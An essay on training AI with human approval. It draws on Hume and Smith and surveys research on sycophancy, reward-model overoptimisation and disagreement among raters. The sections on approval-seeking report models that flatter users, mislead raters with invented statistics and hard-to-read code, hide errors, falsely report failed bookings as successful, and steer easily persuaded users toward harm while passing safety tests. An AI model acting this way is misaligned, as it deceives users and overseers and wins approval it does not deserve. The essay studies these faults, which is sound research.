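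Byrnes argues that people already work this way when they act from pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but he is put off when he imagines what Hugh would think of the trick. Other motives may still outweigh his reluctance. Adam Smith made a similar point when he distinguished receiving praise from deserving it.

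The example makes it plausible that an intelligent being can care about approval without trying to get it by deception, but it does not show how to build a machine like Alex. Byrnes says a powerful machine would consider far too many plans for any person to inspect, so it would need a learned imitation of the person, and the imitation may be wrong. He also says the imitation may be unable to judge a plan in advanced physics that the person would not understand. One reader added that if imagined approval drifts away from what is really good, nothing corrects it. Alex, by contrast, can at least talk to Hugh. Byrnes says he has no plan for making such machines safe.

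### Predicting moral verdicts

In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that predicts how people would judge anyone's conduct. They trained it on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgements from people in the United States. Users could type in an act and get a verdict. Delphi rated driving a friend to the airport as good, but not if the car was stolen. People who checked its answers about situations not in its training data accepted about 92 per cent of them.

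Those situations came from the same collections as the training examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how Delphi handles unusual questions. Users soon found that Delphi approved of committing genocide if it made everybody happy. It had presumably learned that making people happy usually counts in favour of an act, but not that happiness cannot excuse genocide. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reported that Delphi judged new situations better than language models without this training, but had limited awareness of other cultures and was prone to social biases. The researchers also found promise in combining Delphi with explicit moral principles, an approach they took from the philosopher John Rawls.

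Delphi predicts many moral verdicts correctly, though nobody has given it anything like Hume's feeling of blame. This is compatible with Hume's theory, because Delphi learned from the verdicts of people who do have such feelings. On his theory, Delphi is like someone who has never tasted a pineapple but has read enough about pineapples to predict who will enjoy one.

### Written principles and automatic checks

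Developers of large language models in 2026 commonly combine human ratings with other sources of reward, including a model that rates answers according to written principles. Anthropic introduced one such method, "constitutional AI", in 2022. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, such as avoiding harm, and developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using such principles, and developers fit a reward model to its choices as they would to a human rater's. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness.

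This method needs far fewer human ratings, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. But a principle that forbids harmful answers does not specify which answers are harmful, just as a law that requires reasonable care does not set a speed for driving in the rain. The rating model's judgement therefore depends on what it has learned from human writing and earlier human ratings. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer set of principles for its models, including the reasons behind them. These reasons may help with cases that the principles do not mention, but a model still has to interpret them.

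The other source of reward is an automatic check, which gives a reward if a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described using both sources for its R1 model, with automatic checks for mathematics and programming and reward models for how helpful and harmless the answers were. Flattery does not affect an automatic check, but a model can still exploit a weak one, as the trivial tests in the MONA experiment show. Automatic checks work only where a program can recognise the right answer. No such check can determine whether J.'s neighbour took advantage of him, so for such questions developers still rely on human raters or on models that have learned from human judgements.

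## What goes wrong when a machine is trained to win approval?

Suppose J.'s neighbour asks a chatbot whether he treated J. badly. The chatbot could answer honestly that he did, or soothe him by answering that J. could always have asked for money. If the neighbour clicks the thumbs-up only for the soothing reply, training on his clicks will make such replies more common. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or good advice. It is the best-known fault of training on approval, but such training can also teach a model to mislead raters who want the truth.

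### Raters who like agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said he liked it. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

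To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the chance of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

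Training can magnify a small bias, however. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and 56 per cent of raters prefer it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a score 0.24 higher. If a model starts by giving the two answers equally often, and the penalty for departing from its starting behaviour has a weight of 0.1, it will end up giving the agreeable answer about 92 per cent of the time.

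In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

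The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra source of reward. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main source of reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing only the clicks. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

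Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI had therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to check it, and such a check is unlikely to catch a model that is too good at pleasing people.

### How much do raters contribute?

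Two studies from late 2026 suggest that raters are less to blame than many researchers had assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. They had a language model grade answers from three collections of human comparisons on a scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement, and judge whether the user's claim was sound.

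| Collection | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, for a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters leaned towards agreement by 10.6 points in the first collection, the one Sharma and colleagues had sampled, and by only 1.5 in the last. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often appropriate. That is true on average, but results varied widely between collections in the cases that matter most, where users made unsound claims about morals or personal relationships, as J.'s neighbour might. In these cases, the lean towards agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena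 but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred to see such users challenged.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. Developers had first trained the models to imitate example answers. After that stage, each model's score on each of three sycophancy tests was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage that used automatic checks, when the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

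These results count strongly against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. They don't fully rule out human approval as a cause, though. Developers often take their example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and those models may already have learned to please raters. Training on user clicks may also reward flattery more than training on paid comparisons does.

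### Raters who cannot check the answer

A rater who wants only the truth may still approve of something false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to each, one that corrected it and one that argued persuasively for it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Those who chose the wrong answer were misled rather than flattered, because the misconception was someone else's.

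Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training affects this problem. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more if they judged correctly. The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF:

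| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

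The models' outputs were correct barely more often after training than before. An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazy.

The models had become more persuasive. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented convincing statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

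Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem. The experiment used small models that are now old. For programs, it used the two simple tests instead of human ratings because no large enough collection of ratings existed. The tests matched raters' verdicts almost as well as two raters matched each other.

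Sometimes a rater cannot see everything the machine did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rater values a working installation at 6, a failure he knows about at −5, a hidden failure at −8 and no attempt at 0, and that half of all attempts fail. On average, an attempt is worth 0.5 to him if the assistant reports errors and −1 if it hides them.

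But when the log shows nothing, the rater has to guess what happened. If he thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 75 per cent chance that the assistant never tried, he values the empty log at −2. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 2 on average, so training will teach the assistant to hide them. If he swapped the two probabilities, hiding errors would seem to be worth 0 and reporting them would seem better.

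The value a rater sees equals the true value, plus whatever he overestimates, minus whatever he underestimates. Lang and colleagues proved that whenever training replaces the best conduct with conduct that is worse but looks better, either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. They call a growing overestimate "deceptive inflation". They call it "overjustification" when a machine does worse work in order to stop the rater underestimating it. A doctoral student does this when he spends a whole meeting proving how hard he worked last week and leaves no time to plan the coming week.

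### Users who are easily won over

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, but it does have information about users who click on a thumb, because they have just been talking to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on clicks from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In one version of this, 98 per cent of users gave sensible feedback, and the other 2 per cent approved if the chatbot encouraged them. After training, the chatbot encouraged the 2 per cent and gave everyone else proper advice.

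The chatbot could identify from a user's background who was easy to persuade, so it could encourage those users without losing the approval of the sensible majority. If it had been forced to advise everyone in the same way, the majority's approval would have determined what it learned. The researchers had described the easily persuaded users to it as gullible or dependent, but they found the same pattern when they left this description out. The chatbot's scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change, because those tests did not include the cues that set off the harmful advice.

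In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and could not see it for themselves, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, so it cannot show how many real users would reward such conduct. But models respond to information about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased such agreement, so the models were not only adapting to the individual user.

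### Pushing a reward model too far

In all these cases, the machine wins approval it does not deserve. It can also win high scores from a reward model for answers the raters would dislike. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford the human ratings needed to study this, so they used a large reward model instead. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices between answers. Then they selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the large model scored them.

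The simplest way to do this is to have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in true score, meaning the large model's score, followed the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The number a gives the rate at which the true score first rises, and b determines how soon it turns down. The gain is largest when d is a/2b and disappears when d is twice that. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the formula gives:

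| Number of answers to choose from | Divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

On these figures, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four, although the smaller reward model scores it much higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

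Random errors in the reward model would not make the true score fall. Suppose the errors are unrelated to quality and vary as much as quality does. An answer that scores 2 above average is then really about 1 above, and one that scores 4 above is about 2 above. The scores overstate the differences, but a higher score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that simple noise could not fully explain the fall. The true score probably falls because the reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers.

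Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the researchers found no simple rule for the amount of data, so developers cannot tell when to stop from the number of comparisons alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model.

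### What have the remedies achieved?

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to penalise a model for diverging from its starting version. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the true score that a model could reach at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

Better judges would reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the reward model for Claude 2 to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. A hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. Adding a request for truthfulness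 to the reward model's input reduced sycophancy, but much less than a perfect judge would have.

Developers therefore want to help raters check answers, for example by having other models criticise an answer or argue against it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at identifying faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model.

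If raters see only part of what happened, developers can allow for this when they interpret the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this method in four simple simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best action in three of them, once by luck. The method cannot always work, because two actions may look identical to the rater, and then no number of ratings will show which one he would prefer if he knew the facts.

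Asking users for a rating later should help when they will discover the truth anyway, as when someone arrives at an airport without a ticket, but a short delay may not be enough. In one setting that Williams and colleagues tested, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave some of their feedback after they had decided. They enjoyed the harmful activity at first, so the model learned to leave out the risks and encourage them to try it. The researchers admit that this setting was unrealistic, but people often enjoy a harmful habit before it hurts them.

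Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies during training. Mixing in examples of safe conduct, up to 75 per cent of the data, hardly reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The other remedy, having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. But the booking assistant, no longer rewarded for lying, began discouraging users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

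Developers can also instruct a model that rates answers to penalise flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model with instructions that stressed these values or played them down. After 1,000 steps, stressing them produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement, so rewriting the instructions makes a modest difference.

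Researchers and companies use different tests for sycophancy, so it is hard to say how far it has fallen overall. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on its own sycophancy test than Claude Opus 4.1. In June 2026 it described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" replies. OpenAI has promised to test every new model for sycophancy before release. The small open models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 still took the user's side on matters of opinion more than 90 per cent of the time, and gave up correct answers under pressure in 43 to 68 per cent of cases.

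### Is approval itself at fault?

A defender of training on approval can reply that developers have collected approval badly. Hume would not have trusted a rater who was hurried, ignorant of the facts or eager for praise. The 2026 comparison of three collections supports this reply, since people disagreed most about flattery where the collectors had asked different people in different ways. The reading task that Wen and colleagues used also supports it, because its correct answers were the verdicts of three to five people with no time limit, and these more careful judgements exposed the mistakes people made in a hurry.

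But careful judgement at the start is not enough. One of the reward models for that task imitated raters who also had no time limit, and training on it increased the error rate more than anything else in the experiment. The simulated raters that Gao and colleagues used were never hurried, flattered or inconsistent, yet the true score still fell when optimisation went too far, because a model's prediction of approval differs from the approval itself.

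Developers can reduce that difference by training again on people's ratings of the new answers. Raters will mark down answers that have become plainly bad, so retraining will correct those. But if the model has learned to argue well for false answers, retraining will not correct it, because raters approve of those answers more than before.

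## Whose approval is learned when people disagree?

Raters who know the facts and take their time may still disagree, yet developers usually fit a single reward model to all their choices. Hume thought moral disagreement does not go very deep. In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, he held that morality implies "some sentiment common to all mankind". He thought that what satisfies one man's ambition will not satisfy another's, but that everyone's humanity, or concern for human happiness, favours the same conduct. A tyrant's cruelty therefore displeases even people who live far away or long after him.

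Hume admitted to one doubt, which was that if a theory as obvious as his were true, everyone would have accepted it long ago. People had measured the earth and explained the tides, but they still disputed the foundation of their moral duties.

### The Rhine and the Rhone

In *A Dialogue*, published with the *Enquiry*, Hume considered how much moral customs differ. A traveller called Palamedes describes a country where everyone admires a man named Alcheic, who has married his sister, killed his child and helped to murder a friend who once saved his life. Palamedes then reveals that he was describing the morals of the ancients, especially the Athenians, and that the murdered friend is Julius Caesar. The narrator replies with an equally unflattering account of the French, who will kill a friend in a duel over a joke. Palamedes concludes that moral judgements rest chiefly on "fashion, vogue,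 custom, and law".

The narrator answers that the Rhine and the Rhone rise in the same mountain and obey the same gravity, but one flows north and the other south because the ground slopes differently. Likewise, people everywhere approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable, but their circumstances and beliefs differ. An Athenian who left his baby to die thought poverty would be worse for it than death. The ancients admired men who killed tyrants, but Hume thought they would have felt differently if someone had clearly shown them the harm assassination does. People at war prize courage more than people at peace do. The French valued easy company between men and women above strict fidelity, and Hume thought both were good but hard to reconcile.

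Information can correct a rater who is mistaken about the effects of an act, and raters in different circumstances may each be right about their own circumstances. The French example is harder because two people who know all the facts may still weigh fidelity against good company differently, as two ideal observers might. Hume wrote that customs sometimes "incline too much" to one side, but he did not say how to tell when they do.

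Hume conceded that people often reach very different conclusions from the same principles, and that chance greatly influences manners. At the end, Palamedes contrasts the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who indulged himself in public, with the French Christian Blaise Pascal, who denied himself innocent pleasures even in private. Both had many admirers. In his largest concession, Hume replied that such men lead "artificial lives" under the influence of philosophy or religion, and that nobody can predict what will please them, just as an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum. If so, his common standard covers only people whose feelings religion and philosophy have not shaped. A developer who applied this standard would have to discard ratings from many religious people, who would reasonably object that the developer had taken sides.

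### One score for everyone

Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B. If they get their preferred answer instead of the other, each of the 60 gains 1 unit and each of the 40 gains 5.

| Answer given | Gain to each of the 60 | Gain to each of the 40 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B to everyone | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Each person's favourite | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

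Raters choose response A over response B in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A the higher score, although B does more good on average. Training can then magnify this small majority, as it does a slight preference for agreement, until the model hardly ever gives B.

The averages in the table are meaningful only if we can compare one person's gain with another's. A woman who says that an answer matters five times as much to her may just use bigger numbers than other people do. Anyone who rejects all such comparisons cannot say that B is better overall, but some of these comparisons are hard to reject. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students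 from poor families. Training on all users' choices between answers teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

The reward model in this example has no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in such cases the usual training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs of answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

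The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, even though most raters prefer A to either of the others. The developers have only added C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Raters who prefer A also have a reason to lie, because if 30 of the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 55 per cent and A would win.

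A better formula would not reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another, because comparisons record only which one they chose. If each of the 40 gained only 1 from B, they would make the same choices, but A would then have the higher average gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average gains from comparisons alone. They also showed that the usual training gets this order right if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. The training therefore works when people's differences resemble random noise, but it can fail when an answer matters a great deal to a few people.

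Ignoring strength of feeling is sometimes an advantage because, as the same researchers point out, it could be dangerous to give most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences. They propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the model's input, such as who is rating, affects the choices. Developers can then examine the answer or make the machine avoid it, though avoiding every answer that divides people would not help the students who need the grant.

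### How much do people disagree?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, partly about values and controversial subjects. In each of 8,011 conversations, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' ranking varied with who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied considerably. Some may also be due to topic, because participants chose their own topics and a model may be better at some than others.

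The American sample resembled the country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. Even the sample's favourite model came first only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three random competitors. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but in most of these comparisons people preferred another model.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group came from only one part of the population, such as men, everyone else tended to get a model that suited them less. In one case, a group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100 Americans did. But non-white people were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

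Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found wide disagreement within countries. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose one of four answers to each. The values expressed in the answers varied on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, the average was near the middle of both scales, but many people leaned clearly in each direction.

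The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all of them leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional responses in Hindi.

This uniformity limits what developers can learn from raters, who can choose only among the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour each kind of value, using another model as the judge in place of human raters. Training on the usual answers barely changed the models' behaviour. When models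 were trained on the more varied answers, the judge preferred their answers to the original model's, usually in about 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

They used the same technique to build Community Alignment, the collection in which raters showed the weakest preference for agreement with the user. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. The older HH-RLHF collection has 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people and does not record who made each one, so nobody can use it to identify which raters disagreed.

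Neither study measured moral approbation. One person who tells a chatbot that he is struggling with a loss may want it to mention his faith, while another may want secular comfort. Both want kindness, and neither has to think the other is wrong. Hume's comparison with rivers fits this case well, but it helps less when people disagree about abortion, where a chatbot that gives one person's preferred answer may be telling others that they are doing wrong.

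### What should developers do about it?

One option is to collect ratings instead of comparisons and choose the answer with the highest average. This would take into account how much the Pell Grant matters to those who need it. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that numerical ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are, and a rater who wants more influence can push the slider to the end. Gabriel (2020) also argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that maximising satisfied preferences ignores how the benefits are distributed. If enough people mildly enjoyed jokes about a small minority, their combined pleasure could outweigh the hurt to its members.

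Separate models for different people or groups do best in the 60/40 example, with an average gain of 2.6, and nobody has to decide whose gains count for more. They are the obvious solution for the two people in mourning. They suit J.'s neighbour much less well, because a model trained on his approval may produce the answer that he owes J. nothing, and J. has no say in the matter. Separate models for each country raise a similar problem. Gabriel argues that a practice can be oppressive even if most people in a society support it, and that a global technology may be hard to divide along national lines.

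Developers could also choose a voting rule openly. They already use one when they fit a reward model to everyone's comparisons, so they might as well pick a rule whose faults they know and can defend. Gabriel cites work by the economist Kenneth Arrow and others, who proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one breaks some condition that seems reasonable. The Borda count breaks one such condition when adding C changes the order of A and B. A voting rule also doesn't determine who gets a vote, and the simulations with small groups suggest that choice may matter as much as the rule.

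Gabriel recommends looking for principles that people with different values can accept as fair. He argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, they could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagreed. He takes this point from the American philosopher John Rawls. He describes three ways to look for fair principles.

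The first approach is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they think rights promote welfare. But people agree most readily on what nobody may do to anyone, which leaves many of a machine's choices open. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant.

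Another way is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who did not know whether he would be among the 60 or the 40 would presumably choose B, because he would risk losing 1 instead of 5. He would still face the problem of comparing the two groups' gains. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want machines to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that the worst-off benefit most.

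The remaining way is to let people discuss and vote on the principles themselves. People have then actually endorsed the result, which gives it a legitimacy that a philosopher's thought experiment lacks. But someone must first decide who votes and how, and people may disagree about that too.

All three start from the conviction that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral judgement. Someone who thinks that his religion should govern everyone will not accept that conviction. Gabriel's proposal is therefore not neutral, but it requires less agreement than a complete moral theory would. It also gives J.'s neighbour no special authority over a question that concerns J.

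Gabriel warns against tying machines too closely to present morality, because people have often accepted serious injustices and may be doing so now. Including everyone affected offers some protection, since enslaved people would hardly have voted for slavery. But it cannot protect those unable to take part, such as animals and people not yet born.

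## Does approval show what people value, or shape it?

Whatever rule developers use to combine people's ratings, they assume the ratings record values those people already have. But approval also changes the people who receive it. A boy may come to care about honesty or ruthlessness, depending on which his friends praise. Chatbots now praise and criticise their users too, so one that learns from people's approval can also influence what they approve of.

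### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Hume thought that even virtue, beauty and wealth do little for a man's pride unless other people think well of him for them. In *Of the love of fame*, he gave two reasons. Through sympathy, the man shares the pleasure that others take in him, and he also treats their good opinion as evidence that he deserves it. Hume noted that people enjoy praise most when they respect the person who gives it and it matches what they already think of themselves. A merchant, for example, cares little about a reputation for learning. Plagiarists seem to be an exception, since they enjoy praise they know they have not earned. Hume called this "a kind of castle-building", in which they use other people's belief to make their fantasy feel more solid.

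In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, Hume argued that the love of fame also strengthens morality. People who want a good reputation often consider how their conduct looks to others, and this habit of "surveying ourselves, as it were, in reflection" keeps their sense of right and wrong alive. He added that they want a good reputation mainly so that they can think well of themselves, because their own judgement is shaky and needs support. This is plausible, but the support depends on the quality of other people's judgement, and someone surrounded by flatterers will learn very little from it, however often he surveys himself.

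Adam Smith thought that a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that society provides. But Smith thought people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, that is, to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it.

Smith supported this distinction with the example of unearned praise. Someone who praises us for an action we did not do, or a motive we did not have, is really praising another person, and Smith thought we should get no satisfaction from it. He compared this to compliments on a woman's complexion when she is wearing make-up, which ought to remind her how she looks without it. Vain people do enjoy such praise, but Smith considered this a weakness that depends on self-deception. A man can also be content with a good action that nobody knows about, because he knows how an impartial spectator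 would regard it.

Smith also observed that other people's agreement matters more to us when we are less sure of our own judgement. Mathematicians can prove their results, so they can be calm about how the public receives them. Poets have no such proof, and the French dramatist Racine was so hurt by the failure of his *Phèdre* that he stopped writing for the stage. Moral questions are more like poetry, because a man who wonders whether he treated a friend badly has no proof to check. He is therefore likely to give considerable weight to what others tell him.

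### Approval as a reward

Hume and Smith described how approval affects people who already have moral views. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* uses a similar idea to explain how norms spread in the first place. It argues that, from early in human history, approval made people more likely to repeat an action, as food does, and disapproval made them less likely to, as pain does.

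One argument is that learning from other people's disapproval is safer than learning from one's own mistakes, and can make the mistake easier to identify. A child who learns that a mushroom is poisonous by eating it may die, whereas a scolding only upsets him. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced relative can object to his technique while he is still sowing. The other argument is that early humans owned very little, so they depended on a good reputation to find partners for hunting and raising children.

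The first argument works only if the people who approve and disapprove are trying to help. The article addresses this concern with the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of collective hunting, which he dates to as early as 1.8 million years ago. Everyone at the hunt could see who took too much, and they had weapons against a bully. Parents therefore had good reason to teach their children to share, and the children had good reason to listen.

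The article offers this only as a possible history. It defines a norm simply as a regularity in behaviour, so it explains why people in a group act alike better than why they think they ought to. Approval can also pass on mistakes as easily as knowledge, since a father who wrongly believes that a mushroom is poisonous will scold his son as sharply as one who is right.

It is also unclear why people care about approval at all. The article suggests that babies learn to care. A happy parent brings food and warmth while an angry one makes frightening noises, so children come to value their parents' approval for its own sake. Byrnes thinks that the pleasure of being approved of is innate, and in 2025 he called it "Approval Reward". *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* gives the example of him talking to a woman called Zoe. His brain rewards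 him if she is paying attention to him and seems pleased, and punishes him if she seems displeased. The reward then extends to times when he only imagines what she would think.

Byrnes uses this to explain pride and why people follow norms when nobody is watching. He also claims that the desires people regard as truly their own are mostly the ones that would impress their friends and the people they look up to, so approval would largely determine which desires they count as their values. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire readers, he will think of reading as what he really wants and blame his walks on restlessness, whereas he would blame his reading on laziness if they admired walkers.

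Byrnes's evidence consists mostly of everyday examples. He thinks people who save for three months to buy a car enjoy being proud of the plan from the first day, so they aren't only giving something up for a later benefit. He noticed that when someone he respects compliments one of his essays, he wants to reread it at once, and he suspects he is imagining that person's pleasure at each paragraph. These examples fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a love of approval that people learned as babies.

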